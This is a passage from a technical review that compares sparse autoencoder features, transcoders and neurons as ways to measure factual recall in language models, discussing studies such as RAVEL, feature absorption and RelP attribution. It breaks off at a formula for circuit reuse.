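The score should suffer less interference because each feature combines the activations of a whole layer. Suppose that $h$ is a sum of the model's own feature directions $d_j$ with strengths $a_j$. Before the threshold, the value of SAE feature $k$ is

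$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j a_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j)$$

where $w_k$ is the feature's row of $W_{enc}$. If training succeeds, $w_k \cdot d_j$ is close to 1 for one of the model's features and close to 0 for the rest. Let it be 1 for the fact and 0.03, with random signs, for 50 other active features, and let the bias be zero. The interference then has a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 1.06 for the mean of four neurons in the earlier example. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature behaves as follows:

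| Strength of the fact's feature | Chance that the SAE feature is active |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 32% |
| 1 | 99% |

The threshold removes nearly all the interference when the fact is absent, but it also hides weak recall. The model may still be recalling the fact when the score is zero, and a fall in strength from 0.4 to 0.2 would usually go undetected. This is a problem for a study like the one on KN Scores, which compares degrees of recall.

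An SAE also leaves a reconstruction error, $h - \hat{h}$, and the score misses whatever the model represents there. The researcher must choose the dictionary size, which is the number of features in the SAE. Like the choice of neurons, this choice can change what the score measures.

### Removing features and removing neurons

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of features and neurons for factual recall. It comes from the same group that found different neurons for different wordings of a fact. The comparison uses Gemma-2 2B and 9B, facts from ParaRel (a collection of factual statements with several wordings each), and Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for these models.

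They first compared SAE features with three other ways of dividing up the activations of MLP blocks. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and the third method used random directions. For each method, they kept the units whose activation exceeded 30 percent of the largest activation, removed them, and measured

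$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_{before} - P_{after}}{P_{before}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. In the 9B model, removing SAE features lowered it by about 78 percent, roughly 1.3 times the effect of the next best method, ICA. SAE features were also about twice as interpretable as ICA's. The measure of interpretability was how well GPT-4o-mini could predict a unit's activation after seeing the three examples that activated it most. This is a fairly rough test, with only six new examples per unit.

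They then compared neurons with SAE features from the MLP activations, the residual stream after attention, and the residual stream after the MLP block. Removing the post-MLP features had the largest effect, lowering the answer's probability by about 85 percent. This was about 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons, which implies a drop of roughly 45 percent for neurons. Removing a single post-MLP feature lowered the probability by about 60 percent, three times as much as removing a single neuron. Post-MLP features also scored about 0.6 for interpretability, four times as high as neurons.

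Features chosen by activation had surprisingly large effects, given that Dai and colleagues found that neurons chosen this way hardly affected the answer. But the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, including anything that attention has copied or retrieved. Removing a direction from it can delete all of this at once, whereas zeroing a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison. Their effect was only about a tenth smaller than that of post-MLP features, so they still did considerably better than neurons.

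Reconstruction error makes the size of the advantage uncertain. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues set its value to zero, computed $\hat{h}$ from the remaining features, and replaced the original activation with $\hat{h}$. This removed both the selected features and everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.60 originally, 0.20 after replacing the activation with a full reconstruction, and 0.09 after also removing the features. The total drop is 85 percent, but most of it comes from reconstruction error.

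Such damage can be large. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) replaced activations with the SAEs' full reconstructions and tested whether the model could still identify the country and continent a city is in. With the best of four SAEs, the model kept 88 to 95 percent of this knowledge. With the other three, it kept between 0 and 86 percent, depending on the SAE, the layer and the question. These results are for GPT-2 Small, so they don't measure the damage in Gemma.

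One can avoid the problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution:

$$h' = h - f_k\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is now the feature's column of $W_{dec}$. This leaves the reconstruction error in place. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used this kind of intervention to study individual features. Repeating the Gemma experiment in this way would show how much of the 85 percent is due to the features.

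The Gemma study is also not entirely clear about which SAEs it used. The main text says they came from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. But an appendix gives settings for training SAEs with a sigmoid function, which never outputs exactly zero, and a dictionary four times the width of the MLP's hidden layer. Someone repeating the study would need the code to resolve this.

### Inputs with and without the chosen relations

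Even if a feature has a large effect on the answer, its average value may not be a good measure of recall. In a more relevant test, Chen and colleagues varied the facts in the input. They chose five relations, including employer, official language and record label, and identified the features and neurons associated with facts of these kinds. They then built collections of 2,591 facts each, in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the facts had one of the five relations.

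When the inputs included no facts from the chosen relations, the post-MLP features were barely active, while the neurons' mean activation was clearly above zero. As the proportion of these facts increased, the features' mean activation rose, but the neurons' changed little, especially above 60 percent. This is expected if unrelated inputs activate neurons much more than features.

The study's statistical appendix gives a less one-sided picture. It reports Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, for each pair of proportions:

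| Proportions compared | 2B features | 2B neurons | 9B features | 9B neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.62 | 2.53 |
| 20% and 40% | 5.29 | 3.14 | 4.77 | 1.33 |
| 40% and 60% | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.01 | 0.85 |
| 60% and 80% | 3.04 | −0.13 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 80% and 100% | 1.61 | 0.56 | 3.97 | 0.77 |
| 0% and 100% | 11.43 | 6.87 | 12.18 | 5.00 |

Neurons also distinguished 0 from 100 percent very well, and in both models they distinguished 0 from 20 percent better than features did. The test statistics imply about 500 paired values per comparison, but the paper doesn't explain what the pairs are. If each value is an average over many facts, the effects for a single prompt would be much smaller, which matters because a recall score has to work on single prompts.

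The uneven steps are also puzzling. If a fixed set of units has a mean of $A_0$ on unrelated facts and $A_1$ on facts from the chosen relations, its mean on a mixture with proportion $p$ should be

$$A(p) = (1-p)A_0 + pA_1$$

apart from sampling error. The mean should therefore rise by equal steps, so intermediate proportions add little to the comparison of 0 and 100 percent. A mean that stops rising at 60 percent suggests that the units or the method of averaging changed between mixtures. Until this is explained, the values at 0 and 100 percent are probably the most informative.

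Even those values can't show that a feature is specific to one fact. A feature that responds to any question about an employer would be inactive at 0 percent and active at 100 percent. It would be just as active for someone who works at the BBC as for someone who works at Cornell University, and it might respond to the phrase "works for" whether or not the model recalled the employer. A test of specificity would have to compare the fact with other facts about the same subject and other facts with the same relation.

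An SAE's threshold also sets small activations to zero, which can make a feature seem more specific to a fact than it is. In the earlier example, a ReLU neuron had an expected activation of 0.85 without the fact and 1.12 with it. Setting every activation below 5 to zero would reduce these to about 0.05 and 0.10. The neuron would then seem nearly silent without the fact, although its response to the fact would be no more specific than before. A fair comparison would therefore put a threshold on the neurons too, chosen so that they are active as rarely as the features.

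Finally, Chen and colleagues selected neurons by attribution, using a version of integrated gradients, but selected features by high activation. The features therefore probably benefit more from the selection effect, especially as the study doesn't describe setting aside separate wordings for the test. Selecting both by attribution would make the comparison fairer.

The group's experiment on erasing private information gives some separate support for using features. They trained the models on 1,500 invented phone numbers, addresses and email addresses, each worded six ways, and then tried to erase this information by setting MLP weights to zero. When they used features to choose the weights, the models failed on about 70 percent of reworded questions, compared with about 25 percent when they used neurons. This suggests that the features were less tied to one wording. The models also kept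 about 70 percent of unrelated answers with features, compared with 20 percent with neurons. But the two methods set different parts of the weight matrix to zero, so the choice of units may not explain the whole difference.

### Separating facts about the same subject

A score for Ireland's capital should not rise merely because the model is recalling Ireland's currency. RAVEL, a benchmark from Huang and colleagues (2024), tests whether a method can separate facts about the same subject. For example, a researcher copies some feature values from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If those features represent a city's country and nothing else, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. RAVEL's score averages two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others.

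Chaudhary and Geiger applied RAVEL to GPT-2 Small, using 40 cities and trying to change either the country or the continent without changing the other. For each kind of unit, they trained a mask that selects which units to copy. These are the scores for changing the country and the continent, respectively, in percent:

| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 71 and 72 | 73 and 72 |
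| OpenAI's SAE | 73 and 73 | 70 and 70 |
| Bloom's SAE | 43 and 45 | 64 and 62 |
| Directions learned with supervision | 94 and 96 | 94 and 96 |

Two SAEs from Apollo, a research organisation, scored between 39 and 59. The paper's "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates, not MLP neurons, so this result isn't evidence that MLP neurons do as well as SAE features.

A score of 72 may also reflect almost no separation between country and continent. To change the country, the mask copied about 89 percent of the coordinates. The country then changed correctly in 96 or 97 percent of cases, but the continent was correct in fewer than half. To change the continent, the mask copied only about 12 percent of the coordinates. The country stayed correct, but the continent was again correct in fewer than half of cases. If just under half of the city pairs share a continent, copying everything in the first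 case and nothing in the second would give much the same results. The results for OpenAI's SAE follow the same pattern.

The supervised directions come from distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations from examples of the desired change. Their high scores show that linear directions can separate a city's country from its continent, but these SAEs didn't learn suitable ones. An SAE's loss rewards sparse reconstruction but doesn't require separate features for country and continent.

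SAEs for a larger model do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average RAVEL score of 0.706 over five runs on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. The component for changing the intended fact averaged 0.676, which implies about 0.736 for preserving other facts. Interventions on the features evidently still disturb them fairly often.

Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs on RAVEL and seven other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, separated concepts best, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. An SAE with low reconstruction error may therefore not be the best choice for a recall score.

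Even a perfect RAVEL score wouldn't show that a recall score for a single fact is valid. The benchmark selects features for an attribute, such as country, across many cities, so a feature that represents "country" in general would score well. RAVEL also tests the effect of changing features, while a recall score only measures their activations.

### Splitting and absorption

The features available for a fact depend on the dictionary's size. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for capital cities, while a larger one has separate features for European capitals and for Dublin. A still larger one may distinguish Dublin in travel writing from Dublin in quiz questions. Scores based on the small dictionary would not distinguish recall of Ireland's capital from recall of France's.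 With the largest dictionary, the selected features might miss recall in any text unlike the prompts used to select them.

Chen and colleagues reported that the number of features made little difference. They compared dictionaries of four sizes and found that 88 to 94 percent of the active features were in corresponding positions. But the order of an SAE's features is normally arbitrary, so separately trained dictionaries shouldn't agree in this way unless something in their training links the positions. Even then, corresponding positions wouldn't show that the features respond to the same inputs.

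Another problem is feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of "pig" and "mammal". Training penalizes using both features for a pig more than using one, so the SAE may learn a feature for pigs and another for mammals except pigs. They also describe a feature for words starting with "S" that might be active on 95 percent of such words but, for no apparent reason, inactive on the other 5 percent. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes partial absorption, in which the broader feature stays active but at a lower value.

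Absorption can lower a recall score even when the model represents the same information. Suppose the set for Dublin has three features, two of them broad, and each has a value of 2 on the selection prompts. On a new prompt, a narrower feature outside the set replaces the two broad ones. The score, which is the mean of the three values, falls from 2 to 0.67, although the activations may contain just as much information about Ireland and capitals. Replacing neurons was not meant to address falsely low scores like this one, because polysemantic neurons mainly cause falsely high scores.

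### Differences between training runs

An SAE's features also depend on its random starting weights, which are set by a seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features, but Lan and colleagues found that these features span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that span reproducible subspaces.

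Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects the features by comparing SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one common design in Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Yet after 50 million tokens, reconstruction quality was generally very close to the reference SAE's. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well while having mostly different features.

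If "the Dublin feature" exists in one SAE and not in another, its value depends partly on the choice of SAE. The researcher could select features separately in several SAEs and check that the scores change in the same direction between prompts. Where the SAEs agree only on a subspace, it may be better to measure the length of the activation's projection onto that subspace. Suppose one SAE has features along two perpendicular axes and another has them rotated by 45 degrees. The same activation might have feature values of 1 and 0 in the first SAE and 0.71 and 0.71 in the second. The mean feature value would then be 0.5 in the first and 0.71 in the second, but the length of the projection would be 1 in both.

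Training seeds seem to affect RAVEL scores less. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.717 and a standard deviation of 0.009 over five SAEs that differed only in their seed. This standard deviation is still nine times the one Chanin found when repeating the evaluation on one SAE, though the two studies used different SAEs. Chanin also compared four similar SAE variants and found that, on several other measures, the best variant was different for each of three training seeds. Small differences in score are therefore a poor reason to prefer one SAE as an instrument.

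### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Any one fact comes up rarely in ordinary text, so an SAE may well miss a feature specific to it.

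They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, the features' directions (the columns of $W_{dec}$) stayed fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third version fixed the encoder, so random directions determined which inputs activated each feature.

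| SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | up to 0.78 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.63 |
| Fixed directions | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen version also nearly matched full training for interpretability (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen directions are much less random than they sound. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of these activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the permitted movement leaves room to learn a great deal. The completely fixed directions are a stronger control, and full training clearly outperformed them. Still, the score of about 0.6 with random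 directions shows that much of an SAE's apparent success doesn't require learning directions.

A different control trains the SAE normally but on a language model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A random model's activations still depend on the words in the prompt, so an SAE could learn a feature for "capital" or "Ireland" even though the model has stored no facts. A coherent description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that its value measures recall.

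### Known facts and unknown concepts

A researcher measuring recall of Ireland's capital already knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are less suited to such tasks than to discovering concepts the researcher couldn't have named in advance. They cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly, even with few examples or some wrong labels. In another study, by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods detected 500 given concepts better than SAEs did.

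Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier has less to use. They acknowledge that SAE results for known concepts are improving, and they don't argue that SAEs are useless for such concepts.

For a named fact, this suggests training a linear classifier on the activations of the whole layer, using some prompts that call for the answer "Dublin" and some that don't. The classifier can learn a suitable weight for every neuron, and it avoids an SAE's reconstruction error and the need to choose a dictionary. It needs the same control prompts as a neuron-set score, because it could learn to recognise the question instead of the model's recall of the answer. SAE features could then help diagnose errors in the neuron-set score. If the score is unexpectedly high on a prompt about capital gains tax, the features active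 on that prompt may show what raised it.

### Tests for a feature score

An SAE score needs a different random-set baseline, because most features are inactive on any one prompt. In an SAE with 73,728 features and 160 active at each token, four features drawn at random would all be inactive about 99 percent of the time. Almost any positive score would then be higher than the scores of nearly all random sets. The comparison features should come from the same layer and match the selected ones in how often and how strongly they are active on ordinary text. Even then, most random sets will score zero, so comparisons with feature sets selected for other facts are more informative.

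A convincing score should pass these tests:

| Comparison | Required result |
|---|---|
| Matched random features | The selected set rises more from control to test prompts |
| Sets selected for the French capital or the Irish currency | The set for Dublin rises more than both |
| An SAE with fixed random directions | The fully trained SAE separates test from control prompts better |
| An SAE trained on a model with random weights | The same procedure finds no comparable response |
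| SAEs with other seeds and dictionary sizes | The difference between prompts keeps its direction |
| Neurons with a matching threshold | The features separate the prompts better |

A feature score needs the same reserved wordings and control prompts as a neuron-set score. Control prompts are particularly important when the features come from the residual stream, because a feature there may represent the coming word "Dublin" regardless of why the model predicts it. Such a feature would be active both on "Eavan Boland was born in" and on a prompt that supplies the answer for the model to copy.

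Thresholds also complicate the test that combines two countries with two relations. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5, and "Ireland" and a request for a capital each add 0.4 to its value before the threshold is applied. The feature then has a value of 0.8 on "The capital of Ireland is" and zero on the other three prompts. The interaction $I$ is therefore 0.8, although the feature only adds two separate responses. Computing $I$ from the values before the threshold gives zero, so the researcher should report both values of $I$.

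If the researcher also intervenes on the features, the comparison should use other features that are active at the same position, since removing an inactive feature has no effect. Liu and Deng removed features that, judging from the weights, promote a coherent group of words. They compared each one with a feature of matched size from the same layer that was active at the same token. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing the chosen feature changed the model's score for that feature's main associated word more than removing the matched feature did. The matched features had not been chosen to promote that word, so this was a fairly weak test. For recall, the comparison should measure the probability of "Dublin" and include active features that were selected for other facts about Ireland.

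## Transcoder features compared with well-chosen neurons

A transcoder may be better than an SAE for measuring recall because it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In enrichment, information about a subject enters the block and an attribute of the subject comes out. But researchers disagree about whether neurons need replacing, since carefully chosen neurons have done as well as SAE features in some tests.

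### How a transcoder computes its features

Let $x$ be the input to an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders of the form

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

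The loss differs from a standard SAE's only in its target, which is the MLP block's output instead of the input $x$.

Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its row of $W_{enc}$ determines which inputs activate it, and when active it adds its column of $W_{dec}$ to the residual stream. Ideally, a feature for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) would activate when the input combines Ireland with a request for a capital, and would add the direction for "Dublin".

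If a block adds only "Dublin" on both "The capital of Ireland is" and "Eavan Boland was born in", an SAE trained on the block's output receives the same vector for both prompts, so its features can't distinguish the two facts. A transcoder receives the block's input, which differs between the prompts, so it can have one feature for the capital and another for the poet's birthplace. But the loss doesn't guarantee separate features, because a single feature that responds to either input and adds "Dublin" would fit the output just as well, with no more features active.

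Transcoders also make it easier to find out what activates a feature. If feature $i$ in an earlier layer has the value $f_i(x)$, its direct contribution to the input of a later feature $k$ at the same token is

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_k)$$

where $d_i$ is the earlier feature's column of $W_{dec}$ and $e_k$ is the later feature's row of $W_{enc}$. Only $f_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights, so a researcher can list the features that would activate feature $k$ without running any text through the model. The same calculation works for the vectors with which the model represents its input tokens. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-ranked tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Eastern European surnames.

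In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues traced such connections for a feature in the ninth layer without reading any of the text that activated it. They found that features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket contributed to it, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they checked the text, the guess was correct. For a supposed Dublin feature, the same procedure could show early on that the word "capital" is enough to activate it.

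A transcoder still only approximates the block. It may produce the right output through different steps, and its error may be larger on prompts unlike its training text, such as a question about an invented country. Researchers should therefore measure the error on the control prompts as well as on ordinary text.

### Comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random features of an SAE trained on the same MLP inputs in Pythia-410M. They read the texts that most activated each feature, without knowing which kind it was, and found an interpretable pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, which is no real difference. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features. This result is more relevant to recall, because a feature that responds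 to "capital" in any context would be active on a sentence about capital gains.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a larger comparison, and they used SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the input:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

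TopK keeps the $K$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. To judge interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature and then tested how well the explanation identified texts that activate it. With equal numbers of activating and other texts, guessing would be right half the time. They also measured how much the model's predictions worsened when the SAE or transcoder replaced the block's output. These are the results with $K = 32$:

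| Model | Correct identifications, SAE | Correct identifications, skip transcoder | Increase in loss, SAE | Increase in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Explanations of transcoder features also stayed more accurate for weak activations. This is useful for a score that averages activations of every size, because neurons are less specific when moderate activations are included, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found.

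A score based on features would miss whatever passes through the skip connection $W_{skip}$, though, because that signal reaches the output without activating any feature. If the linear part helps turn Ireland into Dublin, the score understates recall. Leaving out the skip connection avoids this but makes the imitation less accurate. In Pythia-160M, a transcoder without one increased the loss by 1.23 percent, slightly more than the SAE did. Paulo and colleagues also found that transcoders suffer from feature absorption about as much as SAEs do.

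Neither study could compare the learned features with the true ones, which are unknown in an ordinary language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model whose MLP blocks each allow only a few of their 8,192 units to be active at once, so the correct dictionary is known. Transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure, with either 4 or 16 active units and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

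This is somewhat surprising, because the SAE has the easier task. It receives the block's output directly and only has to find a sparse description of it, whereas the transcoder must learn both which inputs activate each unit and what the unit adds. The harder task may help by ruling out dictionaries that describe the output well but don't match how the block computes it. The result may not hold for ordinary models, whose MLP blocks don't have the form that a transcoder assumes.

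All three studies judge features by how well people or models can explain them, how well they reproduce activations, or how closely they match a known dictionary. None of them tests a transcoder-based recall score against control prompts. A transcoder score would need the same held-out wordings, matched random features and sets for other facts as an SAE score.

### Comparisons with neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons on a task that resembles arithmetic more than recall. GPT-2 Small tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. They used 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit number, and ranked the features and neurons of one late MLP block by how much their activations varied between prompts. They then set all but the top-ranked ones to zero.

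With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved the behaviour better than the neurons, and a few features recovered most of it. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, and removing it restored performance. That feature promoted all two-digit numbers about equally, much like the general-purpose neurons that can enter a neuron set.

However, a neuron whose activation varies a lot doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Dai and colleagues had found that neurons chosen by activation were far less influential than neurons chosen by attribution. The experiment shows that transcoder features beat neurons chosen by variance, but it doesn't show how they compare with neurons chosen for their effect on the answer.

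### Cross-layer transcoders and the capital of Texas

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the outputs of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. If five successive blocks each strengthen "Dublin", five separate transcoders may each have a feature for it, and a recall score would average five measurements of the same process. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the process with one feature. But that feature no longer describes a single block, so its value doesn't show where in the model recall takes place.

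Researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to trace how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. According to Arora and colleagues, who later repeated the case with neurons, the Anthropic researchers found separate groups of features for the parts of this process, including one for Texas and one that promotes capitals. Because the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, the Texas group suggests that the model recalls the intermediate fact. KN Scores were meant to detect such recall in two-hop questions.

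Arora and colleagues object that the Anthropic work, like the experiment with GPT-2, didn't compare its features with well-chosen neurons. Anthropic's reported comparison used neurons selected by how active they were.

### How RelP selects neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated neurons for two reasons. Many had measured the MLP block's output, whose coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, instead of the hidden layer. Most had also used integrated gradients, which needs several runs per prompt and can be noisy in deep models. They replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which takes four steps:

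1. Run the model on the prompt and record every activation. Also record the quantities that make the model nonlinear: the weights with which attention combines tokens, the factor by which each normalisation rescales the residual stream, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ inside Swish.
2. Compute the gradient of the answer's score backwards through the model, treating all the quantities from the first step's second group as constants.
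3. Halve the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies a gate value by a linear value.
4. Multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient.

If $m$ is the answer's score and $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, the result is

$$\text{Attr}(h_j) = h_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}$$

When the researcher has a pair of prompts with different answers, they multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts instead of by $h_j$.

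The halving prevents double counting. Take a gated neuron with a gate input of 3 and a linear input of 2, which has an activation of 5.7. With the Swish factor held constant, the activation is proportional to each input, so multiplying each input by its gradient assigns 5.7 to each, for a total of 11.4, twice the actual activation. Halving assigns about 2.9 to each, so contributions add up to the same total from layer to layer. RelP also needs only one backward run, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

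Holding these quantities constant changes which neurons the method selects. An entropy neuron in the last layer affects the answer almost entirely through how much the final normalisation shrinks the scores. RelP treats that factor as fixed, so it should give such a neuron an attribution near zero, which is an advantage for a recall score. But RelP will also miss a neuron whose effect comes from changing where a later layer attends, and Chen, Cao and colleagues' work suggests that attention helps determine which knowledge neurons become active.

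### Sparse circuits for agreement

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A typical prompt is "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They wanted to find a small circuit, meaning a set of units that can produce the behaviour largely on their own. They selected units on 300 pairs of prompts per sentence type and tested them on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and computed

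$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average margin between the correct and incorrect verb, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units replaced. If the margin is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything replaced and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. They also replaced the circuit and left the rest of the model alone. The same fraction should then be close to 0.

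With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which closed the gap with the SAEs. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. They also found that hidden-layer neurons were competitive with SAE features in two Gemma models.

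The study is good evidence that neurons can describe a computation as compactly as SAE features, and without reconstruction error. It didn't test transcoders directly, so it doesn't show whether they would need fewer units.

The important neurons were spread over several positions in the sentence. In sentences like the one about the secretaries, those at the subject were mostly in the middle layers, and those at the last word were mostly in the final layers. A score that uses only the last token would leave out the neurons at the subject that represent whether it is singular or plural. Such a score may also leave out important neurons for factual recall if enrichment takes place at the subject.

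Agreement is also a much simpler problem than recall. The model has to choose between two forms of a verb, and ordinary text is full of examples. Recalling a capital means producing one name out of many, and any particular capital comes up rarely. A compact circuit for agreement therefore doesn't show that each fact has one.

### The capital of Texas with neurons

Arora and colleagues' version of the Dallas question comes closer to factual recall. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and applied RelP to the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This gave 257 neurons with a substantial contribution. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, written automatically by a language model, and sorted them by hand into six groups that matched those from Anthropic:

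| Group | Neurons | With negative activation | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 4 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 4 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 1 | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | 1 | None given |
| Say a capital | 4 | 3 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 0 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "State" changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. This is hard to explain if the model simply associates Dallas with Austin, and supports the idea that a small set of neurons carries the intermediate fact.

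In a broader test, Arora and colleagues scaled the most important "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. Changing that neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. The interventions are less conclusive about the six groups, because they chose the neurons partly for their descriptions and could choose a different multiplier for each group.

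In the table, 13 of the 23 neurons contribute through negative activations, which is a problem for a neuron-set score. The Texas group also has one neuron of each sign, so the two could cancel in a plain average. A researcher should at least reverse the sign of the neurons that contribute when negative, using each neuron's sign on the selection prompts.

The other problem is that a neuron set may not be specific to one fact. The "say a capital" neuron also matters for other state capitals, so a set for (Texas, capital, Austin) that includes it may score high whenever the model is about to name a capital.

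Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that RelP alone had not removed and that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons seem to be always active, so they resemble the common neurons that Chen, Dejl and Toni removed by counting.

### Why a sparse circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

A sparse circuit is one in which a few units produce the behaviour on the test prompts. Testing on those prompts can't show what else activates the units, so neurons in a sparse circuit may still be polysemantic.

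For example, Arora and colleagues gave the same model 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron's attribution ranked sums ending in 7 above other sums with a probability of 0.990. Yet its automatic description refers to years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents and history. The neuron might respond to any number ending in 7, which would be one broad meaning, or to unrelated things. Either way, someone who used its activation to detect that the model was computing a sum could get a high reading on a text about history.

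That experiment measured attribution, which can be near zero when a neuron is active but irrelevant, so a neuron may look more specific by attribution than by activation. A neuron-set score loses this advantage because it uses attribution only to select the neurons.

### Neurons that recur across examples

A fixed set of neurons also needs to stay relevant across prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10 percent by attribution on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

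If $C_i$ is the set for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, they defined reuse as

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

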